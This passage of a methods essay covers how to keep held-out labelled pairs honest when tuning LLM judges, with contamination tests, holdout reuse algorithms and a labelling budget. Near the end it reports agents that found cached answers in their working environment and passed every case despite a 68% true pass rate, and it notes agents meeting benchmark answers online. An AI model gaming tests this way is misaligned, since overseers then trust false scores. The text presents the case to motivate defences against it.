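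A panel of language-model judges costs less than human raters, but adding more judges won't expose a mistake they all share. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) found that language models agreed with one another more than they agreed with people, with a gap in correlation of 0.09 to 0.15 depending on the dataset and the criterion.

### Removing clauses that came from held-out cases

If the team recorded why it added each clause, it can delete the clauses it added in response to held-out failures and rerun the judge on both the holdout set and the fresh sample. Deleting useful clauses should lower agreement on both. If agreement falls by 5 points on the holdout set but doesn't change on the fresh sample, the clauses were probably fitted to the holdout pairs.

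It's better to remove all the suspect clauses together at first, because the effect of a single clause may be too small to distinguish from chance. A narrow rule might change five verdicts on the holdout set and none on 300 fresh pairs. If removing the whole group has an effect, the team can then test smaller groups.

*RubricRefine* (2026), whose rubric helps AI agents use software tools correctly, shows how to run such a test. It removed one group of rules at a time from all the prompts and ran ten trials, using the same random seeds with and without the rules. Removing the rules on choosing a tool lowered the success rate by 15.8 percentage points for the smaller model, GPT-4.1-mini, but by only 1.2 for GPT-4o, a drop that could be chance. A strong model may follow a rule even when the rubric doesn't state it, so a judge may score just as well without a clause that came from a held-out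 pair.

Other parts of the prompt may also repeat the deleted information. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) deleted a rubric's explicit descriptions of failures, and notes that this doesn't remove all of their meaning from the rubric.

Removing few-shot examples can change the balance of the labels. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) tested the effect of this balance on a judge that accepted or rejected answers to questions about videos, keeping the answers the same and changing only the mix of "yes" and "no" examples. A prompt with mostly "yes" examples raised the measured accuracy of the answers by 26.8 points on one dataset and 15.6 on another, without bringing the judge's verdicts closer to people's. A team that removes held-out examples should therefore replace them with others that have the same balance of labels, and average the results over several sets of replacements.

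Clause removal can't detect a leak if the team chose the prompt only by its holdout score, because no clause came from the holdout pairs. It's also expensive for annotator guidelines, because the team would have to delete the clause, have people relabel the training pairs, and train another reward model.

### Searching for shared text

A much easier check is to search the judge prompt, rubric and guidelines for phrases from the holdout set. Mitra and Mahmud's search for shared eight-word sequences would find a held-out pair pasted in as an example or quoted in a guideline.

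Such a search misses rewordings, and *LogitTrace* (2025) notes that rephrased or translated test items in training data can still affect results. A team can instead compare meanings by converting texts to vectors and measuring their similarity. *StepGuard* (2026) did this for its training and test data and found that at least 99.7% of the test instructions had a similarity below 0.90 to their closest match in training. The paper notes that similarity can't show whether an overlap affected performance, so it also tested a model trained on filtered data and found no systematic drop.

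A similarity search on a rubric can also produce false matches, because a criterion such as "Gives a usable answer before any background" will resemble many pairs, whether or not one of them inspired it. Fresh pairs from the same source can provide a baseline. If the criteria are clearly closer to the held-out pairs than to the fresh ones, someone probably wrote them with the held-out pairs in mind, but the lack of a clear difference doesn't rule out a leak.

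### Testing model weights with CoDeC

If the holdout set has been public, the team also needs to know whether its judge's base model memorised it. Canary strings are one check, but they work only if the copies kept the string. Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues developed a statistical test that works on the data itself. Zawalski and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning*, call it CoDeC, and it has four steps:

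1. Give the model one text $x$ from the dataset and record the average log-probability it assigns to each token.
2. Put another text from the same dataset in front of $x$ and record the average again.
3. Subtract the first figure from the second to get $\Delta(x)$.
4. Repeat this for every text. The score is the share of texts for which $\Delta(x)$ is negative.

An extra example usually helps the model with an unfamiliar dataset because it shows the style and subject of the texts. If the model has memorised the dataset, the example adds little and can disrupt its recall, so its predictions get worse.

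The researchers tested CoDeC on models with known training data. A dataset from a model's training data scored higher than an unseen one in 99.9% of comparisons, compared with 76% to 90% for three older methods. About 100 texts were enough for a stable score, so 200 pairs would be enough. The researchers treat scores above 80% as a warning. Most unseen datasets score below 20%, but some reach 60%, so the researchers recommend comparing several models on the same data.

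A high score doesn't prove that the model saw the exact texts in the holdout set. A model trained on some questions from MMLU, a large multiple-choice test, also scored high on MMLU questions it hadn't seen. This matters for preference data because teams often split one collection into training and holdout sets. A model trained on the first could score high on the second without any leak.

CoDeC also needs the probabilities of the input tokens, which a commercial judge may not provide. A standard reward model doesn't provide them either, so a team would have to test the language model that the reward model was built from.

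Further training may make some kinds of memorisation harder to find. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) applied reinforcement learning to a contaminated model and then tried to identify the leaked items. After 156 steps, three detectors averaged between 47% and 55%, where guessing gives 50%. They had done only slightly better before this training. CoDeC was not one of the three, and it has the easier task of examining whole datasets.

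### Correcting scores by adding known items to training data

Detecting memorisation doesn't show how much it raised a score. *Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data* (Wei, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes spiking, in which developers add some test items to the training data, with a known number of copies of each. Since the developers know which items the model was trained on, they can learn how its token probabilities differ between those items and unseen ones, and use this to estimate whether it was trained on any other item.

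The corrected score is

$$\hat{\mu} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[m_i c_i + (1-m_i)\,y_i\right],$$

where $y_i$ is 1 if the model got item $i$ right and 0 if it didn't, $m_i$ is the estimated probability that the item leaked, and $c_i$ is the estimated probability that a clean model would get it right. Suppose a judge gets a pair right, the pair has an 80% chance of having leaked, and a clean judge would have a 75% chance of getting it right. The pair then counts as $0.8 \times 0.75 + 0.2 \times 1 = 0.8$ of a correct answer.

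The researchers tested this with two 8-billion-parameter models that differed only in whether their training data included copies of several test sets. They simulated tests of 500 MMLU questions, 30% of which had leaked.

| Leaked questions | Typical error, uncorrected | Typical error, corrected |
|---|---|---|
| One copy each | 1.8 points | 2.3 points |
| 64 or 256 copies each | 13.1 points | 1.8 points |
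| 64 or 256 copies each, hard questions only | 29.2 points | 15.4 points |

*From Wei and colleagues.*

The correction works well when the leaked questions are a random sample and the model has seen them many times. When the model has seen them only once, they are barely distinguishable from clean ones, so correcting the score doesn't help. When only hard questions leak, a large error remains. This could matter for preference pairs, since people are more likely to quote and discuss difficult or surprising cases than routine ones.

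The simulation covers only exact copies, and the method needs the cooperation of whoever trains the model. A team that starts from another company's base model can't spike that model's pretraining data. But the company could spike the data with ordinary text and publish a list of the passages, which the team might be able to use to correct scores on a holdout set it never showed the company. When the researchers calibrated a simpler correction on Wikipedia passages, it still reduced the error on heavily leaked MMLU questions from 13.1 to 5.5 points.

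### Leaks that leave no trace in the weights

Tests on model weights can't detect a leak that exists only in a judge prompt. CoDeC, for example, uses a model's weights and the text of the holdout set. If an engineer reads 50 failures and adds ten rules to the prompt, neither input changes, so CoDeC gives exactly the same score, even if measured agreement has risen from 75% to 100%. The yes/no experiment produced a large change of this kind without any change to the judge's weights.

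Annotator guidelines are a less obvious case, because a revised clause does eventually affect a reward model's weights, through labels on thousands of other pairs. But the model is never trained on the held-out prompts or responses, so a test for memorised text would not detect the leak. The spiking correction would also treat the held-out pairs as clean and leave the inflated score almost unchanged.

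A judge that can search the web could also find the human labels online if the team has published its pairs. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026) describes a similar problem, in which agents come across a benchmark's questions, or even its answers, while they are being tested on it. The evidence would be in the log of pages the judge visited, so the team should keep these logs and check them for its own dataset.

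## Limiting the leak and what each limit costs

A team can read failures and still keep a fair test if it controls who learns what from which pairs. Each measure below does this, but leaves the team with less to read, less detailed answers or more labels to buy.

### Separate sets for examples, tuning and the final test

The simplest rule is to use each labelled example for only one purpose. Husain and Shankar (2026), in *How many examples do I need for an eval?*, recommend labelling 100 to 200 examples for each type of failure the judge must detect. They recommend using 10 to 20% of them as examples in the prompt, 40 to 45% as a development set for refining the judge, and the remaining 40 to 45% for one final test. Where possible, the development and test sets should each contain 30 to 50 passes and 30 to 50 failures.

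With 200 preference pairs, these proportions leave 80 to 90 for the final test. The resulting estimate is not biased upwards, but it is imprecise. For a judge with a true agreement rate of 75%, the standard error is 4.7 points on 85 pairs, compared with 3.1 on all 200. The judge's score on the 85 pairs could easily fall anywhere between 66% and 84%.

The split also provides only one test, so the team can't repair the judge and run the same test again. If the test exposes overfitting, Husain and Shankar's longer guide, *AI Evals*, advises going back to development and reserving a new, untouched test set.

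### Answers without the failures

A team that needs several tests from one set can limit what each test reveals. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a system that improves prompts automatically, mostly for reviewing contracts and checking legal compliance. A coordinating program splits the cases, with the same share of passes and failures in both parts, and freezes the split. One language model diagnoses failures, another drafts an edit to the prompt, and a third reviews the draft. All three see only training cases. The program keeps an edit if the pass rate on the training cases doesn't fall.

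After each round, the program extracts only the pass rate from the held-out cases, never the details of a failure. It doesn't use this rate to choose edits, but it raises a warning if the training pass rate goes up while the held-out rate doesn't.

The largest collection had 100 cases, 81 for training and 19 held out. One round of optimisation raised the pass rate by 11.1 points on the training cases and 10.5 on the held-out ones, and Wahi thinks gains this similar are unlikely to be a coincidence. But 10.5 points on 19 cases is a net gain of only two passes. If a useless edit changed exactly two results, both would improve by chance one time in four. The gain may well be real, but the held-out cases add little evidence for it.

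Wahi is more cautious about the other collections, where the holdout had only four to eight cases, so each case was worth 12 to 25 points. Wahi calls a score on so few cases "a smoke alarm rather than a measurement". For collections of fewer than 20 cases, the system skips the holdout.

Nakkiran and Błasiok (2018), in *The Generic Holdout*, go further and release only a pass or a fail. They consider a researcher who tests up to $s$ proposals and stops once $k$ of them have passed. If each test has a probability of at most $p$ of passing a bad proposal, the probability that any bad proposal passes is at most

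$$s^k p,$$

because the possible sequences of answers can lead to at most $s^k$ different proposals. For a team that tests up to 50 judge prompts and stops at the first pass, the margin on 200 pairs is 13 points, the same as for 50 prompts fixed in advance. If the team continues until three have passed, the margin grows to 19 points.

The drawback is a high pass mark. Suppose the team wants 95% confidence that any judge that passes has true agreement above 70%. With up to 50 attempts on 200 pairs, it has to set the pass mark at about 83%, and a judge with true agreement of 80% would pass only about one time in eight. The team also never learns its judge's agreement, so Nakkiran and Błasiok suggest keeping another small set to measure it for any judge that passes.

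Losing detail may do less harm to the search itself, because the agents Bertran and colleagues tested did as well with one-bit answers as with full scores.

### Thresholdout

Thresholdout, the algorithm that Dwork and colleagues propose for reusing a holdout set, does give the team numbers. A program holds the pairs and answers questions about them. For a judge, it would work like this:

1. The team submits a judge, and the program measures its agreement on both the development set and the holdout set.
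2. The program compares the gap between the two figures with a threshold, such as 4 points, to which it has added random noise.
3. If the gap is below the threshold, the program reports the development figure. The team learns only that the holdout figure is close to it.
4. If the gap is above the threshold, the program reports the holdout figure with random noise added, and deducts one from a fixed budget.
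5. When the budget reaches zero, the program stops answering.

Dwork and colleagues tested Thresholdout on the simulation with 10,000 meaningless variables, where ordinary reuse of the holdout set had made a coin-flip classifier look over 63% accurate. With a 4-point threshold, the classifier no longer overfitted the holdout set, and its reported accuracy was within about 4 points of its true accuracy. In another simulation, 20 of the variables were related to the label, and the analyst could still use them to build a good classifier.

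Both simulations had 10,000 holdout examples. With 200 development pairs and 200 holdout pairs, the gap between the development and holdout scores has a standard error of 4.3 points even for a judge that has overfitted neither set. Chance alone would push the gap past a 4-point threshold about 36% of the time and use up the budget. Raising the threshold to 8.7 points cuts these false alarms to about 5%, but a judge whose development score was 7 points too high would then go undetected about two times in three. The noise that the program adds makes both problems worse.

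The formal guarantee in the paper requires about 1.3 million holdout pairs to answer 50 questions to within 10 points with 95% confidence, even with the smallest possible budget. Evaluating 50 judges fixed in advance, with the same accuracy and confidence, would take about 380 pairs. Dwork and colleagues don't intend the constants in their proof for direct use, and their simulations used less noise than the proof requires.

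Later theory has not changed this for small sets. *Guaranteed Validity for Empirical Approaches to Adaptive Data Analysis* (Rogers, Srebro and colleagues, 2019) compared methods that add noise to their answers with splitting the data into pieces and using each piece once. The noisy methods had better guarantees than splitting only when both the dataset and the number of rounds were large. According to the paper's formula for adding noise to every answer, five answers from 200 pairs would be accurate to within about 66 points, compared with about 26 points for five separate sets of 40 pairs. Neither margin is much use, but splitting gives the smaller one and needs no special software.

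Rogers and colleagues propose Guess and Check, a method that relies less on worst-case assumptions. The analyst supplies an estimate and a margin of error, and a program releases them if the holdout data support them. Each failed check widens the later margins, so the method may suit a team whose development scores are usually about right. In their simulations, it beat data splitting even at modest sample sizes.

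Thresholdout is poorly suited to judge prompts. Nakkiran and Błasiok point out that it soon uses up its budget when many proposals overfit the data that suggested them, and a prompt rewritten to fix failures in the development set is likely to overfit that set.

### A gate that accepts or rejects each change

*Certified Long-Horizon Code Agent Evolution via Validation-Gated Skill Optimization* (Li, Hao and colleagues, 2026) studies a program that accepts or rejects each change to an AI agent's notes. The agent repairs software and writes down lessons from tasks that it sometimes solves and sometimes fails. Before adding new lessons, the program tests the notes with and without them on a fixed panel of 50 held-out tasks, with three attempts at each. It keeps the lessons only if they raise the success rate by at least 2 points. The paper measures the results on another 100 tasks that play no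 part in these decisions.

Over 12 runs of about 1,000 tasks each, the average success rate rose from 63.9% to 78.9% with the gate and ended at 64.9% without it. The gate rejected most proposals, so the final notes contained 396 items in total, compared with 4,446 without it. The gate also more than doubled the average running time, from 50.6 to 122.1 hours.

The panel's guarantee holds even though the program reuses the same tasks and each proposal can depend on earlier verdicts. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every accepted change satisfies

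$$\text{true gain} \ge \text{measured gain} - \left(\sqrt{\frac{2\sigma^2 L}{n}} + \frac{2ML}{3n}\right).$$

Here $n$ is the number of panel tasks, $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the change in success from task to task, and $M$ is a number slightly above 1 that limits the effect of any single task. For the $k$-th accepted change, $L = \ln(N_k\,k(k+1)/\delta)$, where $N_k$ counts the sequences of verdicts that could have led to that change. This applies the bit-counting argument to verdicts. With 60 proposals, about 386 million sequences could lead to a seventh acceptance, but $L$ is only 27.

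Li and colleagues use a slightly tighter version of the formula to calculate the required panel size. The table gives their figures and the same calculation for a judge. Their tasks had a variance of 0.025. If a new judge prompt changes the verdict on 10% of pairs, the variance is about 0.10, so the judge needs more pairs.

| Largest true loss that an accepted change could cause | Panel tasks, software agents | Pairs, judge prompts |
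|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 136 | about 320 |
| 5 points | 239 | about 610 |
| 2 points | 396 | about 1,090 |

*Sizes for 95% confidence with 60 proposals, at most seven accepted, each with a measured gain of at least 5.8 points. The last column extends the calculation by Li and colleagues.*

By the same calculation, the paper's panel of 50 tasks guarantees only that no accepted change made the agent worse by more than about 27 points. The evidence that the gate works comes from the separate 100 tasks. Small panels may still be good enough for choosing between versions. In one set of runs, the final success rate was 80.0% without a panel, 85.0% with 10 tasks, 92.0% with 30 and 92.3% with 50.

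A team could use such a gate for its judge prompts at little running cost, because judge calls are cheap. But the guarantee holds only if the team fixes the number of proposals in advance and shows prompt writers only the verdicts. The guarantee also covers only changes with large measured gains, so a rule based on it would reject many small but real improvements.

### Spending a set

Someone will eventually want to open the held-out pairs, even if the rules forbid it. *Agentic Data Engineering for LLMs* (Ding, Shen and colleagues, 2026) treats held-out results as ordinary feedback once they guide a revision, and requires a fresh held-out test for that revision. In the system it describes, AI agents design training data and rewards for another model. The agents choose among strategies by their scores on one set of problems. The researchers then test the chosen strategy on separate benchmarks,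 and the system stores those results outside the agents' memory.

Separating the problems used for selection from the held-out benchmarks mattered in one run on reward design. The chosen strategy beat a generic reward 52.4% to 49.0% on the selection problems but lost 42.0% to 46.8% on one held-out maths benchmark. It won on two other held-out benchmarks.

The same rule applies to annotator guidelines. If a disagreement in the holdout set leads the team to write a clause, the set is no longer a valid holdout for any reward model trained on labels that follow that clause, though the team can keep the pairs as development data.

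A team can limit the leak to the pairs it reads if it picks them at random before running the judge. For example, it could open 50 of the 200 pairs, find about 12 of the judge's 50 failures among them, and keep the other 150 sealed. If it reads all 50 failures instead, the remaining 150 pairs can't serve as a holdout set, because the judge got all of them right and the same judge would score 100% on them.

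### A log of who saw what

The spending rule depends on knowing which pairs influenced which text. In Ding and colleagues' system, each finding stays linked to the experiment that produced it, and each role receives its own set of information. For example, the component that analyses an experiment doesn't see the hypothesis under test. For a human holdout set, a simple table would handle most of this tracking.

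| Who | What they saw | Pairs | What they changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer | Agreement score only | 1–200 | Kept version 12 of the judge prompt |
| Reviewer | Prompt, responses and label | 41 (the boiler message) | Added the guideline clause on brevity |
| Labelling company | The new clause | None | Labelled 5,000 training pairs |

*An invented log.*

Teams are most likely to leave out the last row. The labelling company never saw a held-out pair, but following the log back from the company's 5,000 labels leads to pair 41. The clause-removal test also depends on such a record.

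A log can record where each rule came from, which the text alone can't show. Wahi distinguishes rules that come from the field from rules that come from the test cases, and asks whether a rule would still be correct if every test case were replaced. A limit on contract length might come from a published standard, or from someone noticing that three failing cases exceeded it. The wording could be identical either way, so only the rule's origin shows whether to distrust it as a product of the test cases.

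People forget to fill in logs, and programs can read files that nobody meant them to see. Ding and colleagues instruct their agents to use only the information supplied. Wahi reports that agents in an early version of the prompt-improving system found cached answers in their working environment and passed every case, although their true pass rate was 68%. The later version runs the agents in isolation, without access to those files.

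Wahi also plants cases that no honest agent can pass, so that a perfect score triggers an investigation. A team could adapt the idea by adding ten pairs of equally good responses and labelling them by coin flip. A judge that hasn't seen the labels has about a one in 1,000 chance of matching all ten. The added pairs would expose copied labels but not a rule inspired by another holdout pair.

### Rotation and release

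Under rotation, each round of training gets its own sealed set. The team checks the judge on it once, then opens it and adds it to the development data. Because new pairs can contain the current policy's responses, rotation also keeps the holdout set up to date.

Rotation makes scores harder to compare over time. *AI Evals* accepts this and recommends judging long-term progress partly by other measures, such as how many users stay. A team can also run the previous judge on each new set as a control, which requires no extra labels.

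Publication can follow the same schedule. If a team publishes only the sets it has retired, the pairs can still end up in pretraining text, but by then no current test relies on them. The disadvantage is that other researchers must wait some months before they can check the labels or repeat the work.

Alternatively, the owner can keep the pairs private and test other people's judges on request. Nakkiran and Błasiok suggest a similar arrangement for science, in which journals hold back part of a shared dataset in a "vault". A paper that passes normal review is then checked against the hidden data, and the vault remains usable until it has caught several false findings. Private testing is stricter than a download that requires permission, since anyone with permission can copy the file. But outsiders can't check the hidden pairs for bad labels, and they have to trust the owner to run the tests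 properly.

### Are the failures too valuable to lock away?

The main objection to all these rules is that they hide the most useful data. *AI Evals* calls reading failures the most important activity in evaluation, and its authors report spending 60 to 80% of their development time on error analysis and evaluation. An engineer can't tell from a score of 75% what to fix. Human labels are also expensive, and a team that has paid for 200 may not want to keep 90 of them hidden.

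Sealing some pairs mainly reduces how many examples of each kind of failure the team sees, because development pairs from the same source contain the same kinds. Even a problem that affects only 1% of pairs has a 63% chance of appearing at least once among 100 development pairs. Under rotation, the team can also read the sealed failures one round later. Losing those examples is therefore a good argument against sealing pairs forever, but a weak one against sealing them until they have been used in one test.

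The cost of labels varies more. Lambert reports one to ten dollars a label, so 150 new pairs cost $150 to $1,500, which is little to pay to avoid training for several rounds on a faulty judge. If each label takes a specialist half an hour, cost is a much stronger objection. A team with only 50 such labels might reasonably read them all, provided it reports the resulting agreement as a development score.

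### Dividing 1,000 pairs over five rounds

Suppose a team can afford 1,000 labelled pairs for five rounds of training. It could start with 250 open pairs (50 for few-shot examples and 200 for development) and use the other 750 for five checks. All pairs that share a prompt should go into the same set.

It could use the 750 sealed pairs in three ways.

| Use of the 750 pairs | Margin that covers all five checks | Pairs open to the team before the fifth check |
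|---|---|---|
| One set, with only a pass or fail each round | 6.6 points | 250 |
| Five sets of 150, each opened after its check | 12.4 points | 850 |
| One set, with the failures read each round | 59 points | 1,000 |

*One-sided margins at 95% confidence, from the simple formulas given earlier.*

The team learns the most by reading the failures in a single set every round, but then only the first check is a fair test. Reporting only pass or fail gives the tightest guarantee, because five results reveal at most five bits and each check uses all 750 pairs. However, the team never reads the failures in the sealed set, and by the fifth round the set's responses come from an outdated policy.

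Rotation seems the better choice for most teams, because both the policy and people's criteria tend to change between rounds. Each check has a standard error of 3.5 points and an 80% chance of detecting a judge whose agreement is 10 points below the reported figure, but it will often miss a 5-point shortfall. Since the team froze each judge before opening the pairs, it can average the five scores to estimate average agreement over the whole project, with a standard error of 1.6 points. A team that cares most about the last judge could instead use 100 pairs for each of the first four checks and 350 for the fifth, which would reduce the fifth check's standard error to 2.3 points.

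The team shouldn't label all 1,000 pairs at the start, because if it revises the guidelines after round 2, the labels for rounds 3 to 5 will follow the old version. It can label 250 pairs first and 150 more just before each check, using the current policy's responses and the current guidelines. The total number of labels stays the same, but the team has to organise labelling six times instead of once.

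The plan also assumes that every judge passes. If the judge fails in round 3, the team will read those 150 pairs to find out why, and will then have to check the repaired judge on pairs it hasn't read. It can use the set reserved for round 4 or buy another 150 pairs, so it should budget for at least one failure.
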